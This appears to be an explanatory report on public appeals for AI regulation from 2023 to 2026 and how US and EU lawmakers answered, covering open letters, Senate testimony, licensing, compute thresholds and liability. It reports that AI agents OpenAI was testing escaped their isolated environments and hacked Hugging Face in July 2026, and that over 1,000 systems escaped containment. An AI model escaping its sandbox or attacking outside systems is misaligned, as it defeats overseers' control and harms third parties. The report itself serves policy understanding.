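# Appeals to Lawmakers to Act on Rapid AI Progress, and How Legislators Have Responded

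## Who appeals to lawmakers, and how lawmakers can answer

Since 2023, people who build, study or test AI have publicly and with growing urgency asked governments to respond to its rapid progress. Some want outside safety tests or more research, and others want a permanent ban on the most powerful systems. As of early December 2026, the United States, where the leading developers are based, still has no federal law written for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

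*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in mid-September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills. By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had identified three serious ones on frontier models, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

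Much of the urgency dates from July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI software. Later investigations found that over several months, more than 1,000 OpenAI systems had escaped the environments meant to isolate them, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. They will face a Republican president, Donald Trump, who promised in September to "never stifle" AI's growth, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

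### Appeals and the people behind them

An appeal is any public request for government action on AI. The most familiar form is the open letter, a short text with many signatures. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" (summarized in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which is common when many people have to agree on a text.

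A petition resembles an open letter, except that anyone may sign, so its influence depends more on how many people sign than on their expertise. Testimony is a statement to a legislative committee, whose members can ask questions. An essay gives one person room to argue at length. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published one of nearly 4,000 words on September 12, 2026, calling for slower development. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts, writing that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls*, which carried a Reuters account, treated Coxon's posts as the turning point of that month. Giving up a job is good evidence that someone is sincere, though not that they are right.

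Anyone can appeal to lawmakers. More than 60 online creators, for example, lead Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. But lawmakers have particular reason to listen to informed observers, people whose work shows them things a legislator cannot easily see, though these observers also have interests of their own.

AI researchers know the methods and how they fail. According to TIME, Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "godfather of AI", left Google in 2023, warned of AI's risks and signed a statement on them with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. However, university researchers rarely see companies' unreleased models, and a scientist who has long publicly argued one side of the question has a reputation to defend.

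Company staff do see those models. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", and that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. The Hill noted that six of them stayed anonymous. Pay and shares give staff a reason to keep quiet, so their public warnings deserve some extra weight.

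Executives know the most about their companies' plans and have the most money at stake. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI both hoped for stock listings that could value them above $1 trillion. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through compliance costs, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter that shares this view. The charge is plausible for some proposals, but it fits less well with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's decision to delay his company's listing until 2027 on safety grounds. Executives who oppose a slowdown also have interests at stake. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the idea, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

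Economists know about labor markets and growth, but rely on others to forecast what AI will be able to do. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signers asked for deeper research and for new policies and institutions. Two of the four organizers had ties to the AI field. Anton Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

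Evaluators such as METR are the closest thing to independent inspectors, but they see only what the companies let them see. OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack but gave them limited data, and the investigators called their review "brief". Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, another testing organization, told NPR that outsiders were relying on developers to investigate themselves and report honestly, and that the developers were doing neither. Evaluators have a stake in how lawmakers respond, since a law requiring outside tests would bring them access and work.

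Former officials know what an agency can enforce, how long it takes to write a rule, and which parts of it a company's lawyers will challenge. They tend to know less about the technology, and some go on to work for the firms they once oversaw.

### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large neural network. Models differ mostly in their weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington policy institute, explains weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's artificial neurons. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, which is why security rules protect them and why people disagree about publishing them. Appeals can also ask the government to hold back. On July 24, 2026, Microsoft,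 Nvidia and others published a letter, which 235 companies signed, opposing limits on models with openly published weights.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in operations. Lawmakers like it because developers can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties apply. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills on frontier models, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The threshold is only a rough guide to how powerful a model is, and it is less reliable as a guide to how dangerous the model is.

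The systems that attacked Hugging Face were AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent carries out tasks over an extended period without human supervision. It can write and run programs, use websites and, as in the July case, look for ways out of its test environment.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Developers have gone part of the way. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent. The fear is that each model would speed up work on the next until people could no longer follow the work, let alone check it. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes Amodei's outline for legislation, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

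Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Nobody has built it, and bills define it in different words. The term also has a second use. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). A White House document on "super intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence concerns systems beyond human ability.

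### What a government can do in reply

The mildest reply is to listen and to speak. A committee can hold a hearing, as a Senate subcommittee did on September 10, 2025 on the administration's AI plans; Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026) is the official record. Lawmakers can also issue statements. In a letter of September 4, 2026 that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the signers made an appeal of their own, and addressed it to the companies. They asked the developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could act. (Scholars call that mismatch the pacing problem, which has nothing to do with pacing in the sense above.)

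A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to a government that no law enforces. Six companies signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to oversee that monitoring, bring in outside assessors and have a board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". AI Central counted 308 words in it, with no deadlines or penalties. The accord may still matter because competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's provision for regular meetings could give them some legal protection.

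An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an order on AI oversight on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing the signing of a similar one. The order created a framework under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to models before releasing them.

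Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These requirements will be binding only if the bill becomes law.

An enacted law is binding, but it may not cover the case people have in mind. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack of Hugging Face.

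Authorities can also enforce existing laws against particular companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the hack, the best-known AI incident of the year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit invokes a general business statute against "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices. Federal authorities also have older powers. In June, CSIS notes, they used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models without any new act of Congress.

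### How a bill becomes law

In the US Congress, lawmakers often publish a bill as a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing it. Once a member introduces the bill, it gets a number and goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on. Most bills get no further. The rest still need time on the floor, where the whole chamber votes. House committees cleared eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

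The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate before a majority can pass a bill. Both chambers must approve identical text, which then goes to the president to sign or veto. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

In 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate and far from the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. A frontier AI law will therefore need support from Republican senators and, in practice, Trump's consent. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce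 it again. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three current proposals, would start only 18 months after it became law.

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, each amend the proposal, then negotiate a text that both must adopt. The AI Act is a regulation, which means it applies directly in every member state. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU enacted it in June 2024. ChatGPT came out halfway through that period, and lawmakers had to rework the text to cover similar systems.

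In the United States, federal law can also override state laws on the same matter. This is called preemption, and Congress can make it broad or narrow. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, included a broad clause that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of that clause. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate in which Matt Schruers of a technology trade association argued for one national standard in place of conflicting state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The sponsors of the three current proposals chose narrow preemption, which would leave stronger state laws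 in force.

### Main appeals and answers, March 2023 to December 2026

Dates for the state and European laws follow CSIS.

- **March 2023:** Elon Musk and others sign an open letter for a six-month pause in AI development.
- **May 2023:** The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic sign the Statement on AI Risk.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.
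- **June 2024:** The EU enacts its AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- **July 2025:** Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models; Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to models before release.
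- **July 13, 2026:** Economists publish "We Must Act Now".
- **July 23, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **July 28, 2026:** Employees of frontier AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **September 8–12, 2026:** Coxon resigns; Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **November 16, 2026:** California sues OpenAI.
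- **November 30, 2026:** Amodei publishes an outline for frontier AI legislation.
- **Early December 2026:** Members of Congress release the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act.

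## The appeals of 2023 and the policy options proposed that year

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. In an open letter dated March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked every developer to stop training anything stronger. Models are now far more capable than GPT-4, so that request is out of date. The policy options proposed that year remain more relevant, and some of them, particularly outside audits and compute thresholds, appear again in the bills of 2026.

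### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not specify which governments should act or what law would support such an order. No US agency then had clear power to halt a training run.

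The labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them. A system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial, but in 2023 nobody had a test that could establish this for a large AI model. Other AI research could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed on March 31, added that products already on the market could stay there. The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute argued that most researchers accepted the computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above a set amount.

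The signers objected mainly to what they called an "out-of-control" race between companies to build systems that even their developers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They feared propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and, eventually, the loss of human control over civilization, and they did not want unelected technology executives to decide such matters. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and, for the most advanced efforts, to limit the growth of compute. They said that point had come.

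The institute cited human cloning and the 1975 Asilomar conference as precedents. At Asilomar, biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the biologists were not competing to bring a product to market. The institute told those worried about foreign rivals that six months was too short for them to catch up, but it also conceded that the governance work would take longer than that. The pause would therefore have been too short for much of the work it was supposed to make possible.

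Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became public on March 29, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised the institute on the text, also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few DeepMind researchers. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. By May 5 the institute counted 27,565 signatures. Early tallies may be inaccurate because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

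No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman told senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he did not say this was to comply with the letter. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies were still rushing ahead, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signer, wrote that no new laws had passed.

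The letter did much better as publicity. Members of the European Parliament wrote a letter in reply, Congress held hearings on large-scale risks, and critics objected that the signers had overlooked the harms AI was already causing. The institute claims to have started the global conversation about AI risk, though it is not a neutral judge and ChatGPT had already done much to start one. Still, few open letters get so many responses from politicians so quickly.

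### Why experts signed

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), examined whether people who signed an open letter agreed with its text. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they wrote to 143 of the earliest signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Their respondents worked on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

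Almost none of these signers had hoped the letter would bring about a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter and worried more about disinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few firms.

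The signatories signed because they wanted AI to slow down in some way and expected the letter to be noticed. Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Others looked to governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, had high expectations of regulators but did not expect a thousand signatures to achieve anything.

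The signers all agreed that AI could not be left entirely to the free market, but they wanted very different rules. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or anyone else to stop, but asked for the power to scrutinize training data and methods. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building any system more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was too high. Vardi and the MIT researcher Phillip Isola raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

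The sample is tiny, consists of people who chose to answer, and leaves out the many thousands who signed later, so it cannot show how common each motive was. But it does show that at least some well-known signers did not support the letter's main request. This matters to legislators when somebody cites a list of names as evidence for a policy. The finding fits the institute's own account that, apart from a few advisers, the signers had no part in drafting the letter and learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

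### The seven recommendations to governments

The letter ended with a one-sentence list of things that governments should build, such as new regulators and an auditing system. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) expanded the list into a brief for lawmakers, with seven recommendations that did not depend on the labs pausing.

The institute wanted governments to require audits by accredited third parties before a developer could deploy a powerful system. The requirement would cover general-purpose systems, systems trained with large amounts of compute and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Auditors would test for risks such as use in weapons, and would issue a certificate only if the developer had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. Governments would enforce this by controlling access to the market. The institute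 borrowed the idea from the "conformity assessments" in the EU's draft AI Act, and contrasted it with the voluntary American framework, under which a company could "accept" a risk that fell on other people.

It also proposed controls on computing power. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialized compute. Governments would monitor data centers, and chip suppliers and cloud providers would have to check who their customers were. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorized training runs. The United States already required licenses to export many of these chips, but only to certain destinations, and some Chinese companies had avoided the rule by renting computers in the cloud. Of the seven recommendations, this one applies earliest in development, before a model exists. It would also require the most from governments,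 which would need a monitoring system that none of them had.

National AI agencies would do much of the supervising. The institute adopted a blueprint by Anton Korinek, one of the economists who organized the "We Must Act Now" statement in 2026. Under it, an agency would decide which advanced systems to oversee, require developers to assess their impact, audit the results and act against the risks it found. It would also publish general lessons for consumers and other developers. The institute added a duty to record safety incidents. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu had already announced a bill for a commission that would prepare the way for such an agency.

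The fourth recommendation was to make developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems for critical functions, strictly liable for harm their systems caused, so that a victim could win in court without proving carelessness. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorized another company to use its system, a victim could recover the full damages from either. This remedy did not quite match the institute's aim of penalizing companies that fail to exercise diligence, because under strict liability even a diligent company has to pay damages.

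To deal with leaks, governments would make developers watermark their models, either by hiding information in the weights or by training the model to respond in a particular way to secret inputs. Meta had recently lost control of its LLaMA model and could not establish who had leaked it. With a watermark, a developer could identify a leaker and sue, but could not get the copies back.

The institute also proposed public funding for AI safety research, which would require only a budget and put no duties on companies. It cited an estimate that only about 100 researchers worldwide worked full time on keeping AI safe and aligned with human intentions, while private investment in AI was nearly $100 billion in 2022. Legislatures would fund research on alignment, reliability and ways of explaining a model's decisions, and would reserve at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory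 for safety projects.

The last recommendation covered AI-generated content and advice. Governments would fund standards for tracing whether content is synthetic and would extend laws like the one California has had in force since 2019, which requires bots to disclose that they are bots. Developers would have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a chatbot favoring a certain airline, and ideally would design systems to put the user's interests first. Professionals who must by law act in a client's interest, such as financial advisers, could rely on AI only if they could prove that it met the same duties of loyalty and care, and they would be responsible for any breach.

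The institute admitted that six months might not be enough for all this, but argued that the pause would "hold the moving target still" while lawmakers worked. Nobody paused, so lawmakers had to make policy while AI kept changing.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The pause letter had come mostly from outside the leading labs, but on May 30 the heads of those labs, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a warning themselves, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The 22-word statement, published in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than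 350 executives, researchers and engineers. At least one legislator, Lieu, also signed.

The organizers deliberately kept the Statement short, having evidently learned from the quarrels over the pause letter, where nearly every line gave somebody a reason not to sign. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to open up discussion. The Statement named no institution, law or deadline, so a person could sign it while favoring a treaty, a research program or no regulation at all. It was useful to legislators as evidence of opinion, because after May 2023 it was hard to claim that only outsiders and science-fiction readers took the risk of extinction seriously.

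Some skeptics suspected that the appeals were public relations, since warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. That suspicion is more plausible for the executives than for academics such as Hinton and Bengio.

### What the witnesses asked the Senate to do

Several signers of the Statement were more specific under oath. Six witnesses testified on AI rules in two sessions of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican.

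The request that got the most attention came on May 16, when Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. The agency would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as copying itself and escaping, and independent experts would audit whether a model met them. He also said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. Senators were not used to a chief executive asking for his own industry to be licensed. The proposal may have been sincere, but it would also have suited a company that could easily afford to comply.

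Marcus, testifying at the same hearing, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. He wanted a nimble agency that could also monitor products after release and recall them, and more money for research into trustworthy AI. Although he had signed the pause letter, he told Hawley that he cared about a moratorium on deployment until developers could make a good case for safety, and was less sure about stopping the training of one particular model.

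Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men about what to regulate. She asked for what IBM called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. A system that screens job applicants would face strict duties, and a restaurant recommender hardly any. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and assess the impact of high-risk uses. She preferred to build on existing regulators. An advantage of her approach is that these agencies already know their sectors. Its weakness is that a general-purpose model has many uses, some of which nobody has thought of when it goes on sale.

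At the second hearing, on July 25, Amodei told the senators that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished model weights, against theft and diversion. He said new and more powerful models should have to pass a set of safety tests before release, some of them run by outsiders. Because the science of such tests was still primitive, he also asked for funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops measurement methods.

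Bengio said that AI of human-level ability might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He asked for coordinated national and international rules, including licenses, and for a large global effort in safety research. He also wanted secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to research defenses against AI systems that had escaped control. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, proposed an agency, licenses for providers, a register of systems and a short list of forbidden behaviors. A kill switch would have to shut down any system that replicated itself or broke into other computers, and providers would have to take any system that broke the rules off the market. Developers would be responsible for working out how to prevent such violations, as makers of aircraft and drugs are.

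So five of the six wanted some check on powerful models before release. None asked Congress to enact the six-month pause, though three had signed the letter.

### Licenses and the agency to grant them

Altman had outlined licensing to the senators, and in July a group of 24 researchers worked out the details in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper starts from three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, both in training and after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Models also spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. For example, users posted LLaMA's weights online within a week of its announcement. Rules that apply only at the point of use, such as those IBM proposed, would therefore come too late to prevent some of the harm.

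The group proposed regulation in layers. Experts would first develop safety standards, and regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. To get companies to comply, a government could begin with voluntary certification. A stricter version would let a supervisory authority publish violations, impose fines and exclude offenders from the market. The strictest would require a license to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. Drug makers already need permission to put a product on the market. Requiring permission for development is rarer, but US law requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

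The main difference between licensing and fines is that a regulator can refuse a license in advance but can impose a fine only after a breach. This matters if the harm would be too great to repair. But a licensing body needs to know what to refuse, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that no robust set of tests for dangerous abilities existed. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Their proposal was much more cautious than Altman's, reserving licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate.

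The paper acknowledged that licensing has drawbacks. Licenses might concentrate the industry in a few approved companies, and developers might move abroad. Officials could abuse their power or come to rely on the expertise of the firms they regulated. The paper's own list of contributors illustrates the worry about dependence, since it included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though all of them wrote in a personal capacity. In two polls cited in the paper, 52% of Americans in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023 supported some form of prior approval.

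Blumenthal and Hawley turned the idea into a one-page legislative framework on September 8. It called for an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment and run programs for managing risk and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also proposed export controls, disclosure of training data, labels for AI-generated images and protections for children. Their licensing plan combined Altman's trigger, powerful models, with Montgomery's, risky uses. This breadth may have helped win support from both parties, but it would have given a new agency an enormous job. The framework had no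 statutory text and did not specify the agency's size, its budget or the exact line between licensed and unlicensed models.

### Where to draw the line

Any licensing law has to identify the models it covers, preferably before anyone trains them. Anderljung and colleagues considered a threshold of 10^26 operations, probably more than any developer had used to train a model by then. They liked it because it is simple and objective, and because a company that can pay for that much compute can usually pay for compliance.

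The group had technical doubts about a fixed threshold. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. The group suggested that the threshold could fall by a formula as models improved on standard tests. Someone could also get around the threshold by taking a published model from just under it and training it further. Closing this loophole might require light duties on models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. Another approach was to exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. That exemption would adjust itself over time, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new algorithm or a better dataset made a seemingly weaker model more dangerous, and the developer would hold most of the information.

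Biden's executive order that October used this number for its reporting requirement, and the FRONTIER Act keeps it. The number has not changed in three years, while models below it have become much more capable, which is the weakness the group described.

### Liability and an international inspectorate

Liability deters companies through the threat of damages in existing courts, and it needs no threshold or tests before release. The proposals differed over how much a victim must prove. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability for the most general systems. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted their oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue companies, and wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. A third proposal, from the paper by Bengio and others discussed below, would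 hold developers liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

Liability may well be the best of these tools for fraud, defamation or a faulty medical answer, but it is a poor one for an engineered pandemic, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Anderljung and colleagues restricted their own proposals to dangers so serious that remedies after the fact would not suffice.

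Some proposals went beyond national law. Six days after his testimony, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict deployment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea in June.

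Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors check that they have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot punish violations, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council. A state can also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. The analogy with AI holds best for chips, which are physical, countable and made by few companies. It fails for a finished model, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Anderljung and colleagues also mentioned gentler arrangements, such as an international standards body, or trade agreements that would help countries gain access to AI in return for helping to limit its spread.

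### A budget share for safety

In October, 24 scientists and scholars published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which set out what they considered the consensus. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Four of the signatories were academics based in China, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, so the appeal was less American than most of that year's.

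The fraction is easy to remember but would be hard to enforce, because a company could count much ordinary product improvement as safety work. For example, a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. The group did not say who would check the accounts.

Their governance proposals were more specific. They said regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and have access to advanced systems before deployment to test for abilities such as breaking into computers or helping to make pandemic pathogens. For future models that might circumvent human control, they said governments must be ready to license development, pause it when worrying abilities appeared, and require security strong enough to resist state hackers. Until the rules existed, companies should make detailed "if-then"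 commitments, naming in advance the safety measure they would take if a test found a certain dangerous ability.

This is a conditional pause, and it answers one complaint about the March letter, which called for all the leading labs to stop at once for a fixed time, whatever their models could do. Under the October proposal, a lab would stop when its own test results warranted it, and only until adequate protections were ready. The proposal therefore depends on reliable tests, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that if developers built advanced autonomous AI that day, nobody would know how to make it safe or how to test its safety properly.

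TIME observed that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts conducted that May. This familiarity is a strength in an appeal to lawmakers. Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who both signed, lent authority to ideas that policy researchers had already examined in detail.

### The options side by side

Congress enacted none of these proposals in 2023. It held hearings and a series of closed Senate forums, and the White House acted by executive order. The proposals were also unfinished, as most of their backers had thought carefully about which models the rules should cover but much less about what should happen to a company that broke them.

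| Option | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (Future of Life Institute) | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | The labs themselves, then governments | A government moratorium; no penalty specified |
| Audit and certificate (Future of Life Institute) | Deploying a general-purpose, compute-heavy or rights-affecting system | Accredited private auditors under a government mandate | No certificate, so no deployment |
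| Control of compute (Future of Life Institute) | Seeking large amounts of AI compute | Governments, through chip suppliers and cloud providers | No access to the compute |
| Fines by a supervisory authority (Anderljung and colleagues) | Developing or deploying a frontier model | A new or existing regulator | Public naming, fines, exclusion from the market |
| License (Anderljung and colleagues) | Wide deployment of a frontier model, possibly its development | A licensing authority | Refusal or loss of the license |
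| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Building a sophisticated general-purpose model, or AI for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body, and courts | Action by the body, private lawsuits |
| Strict liability (Future of Life Institute) | Harm from a general-purpose or critical system | Courts, when victims sue | Damages, without proof of carelessness |
| International inspectorate (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) | A project above a capability or compute threshold | An international authority | Limits on deployment; no penalty specified |
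| One-third of budgets for safety (Bengio and colleagues) | Being a major technology company or public funder of AI research | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Power to pause development (Bengio and colleagues) | Worrying abilities in an exceptionally capable model | Governments | Development stops until protections are adequate |

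## The appeals from 2024 to 2026

Congress enacted none of the options proposed in 2023. The next prominent appeal, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the AI industry rather than Congress. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers issued the letter on June 4, 2024. According to TIME, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it.

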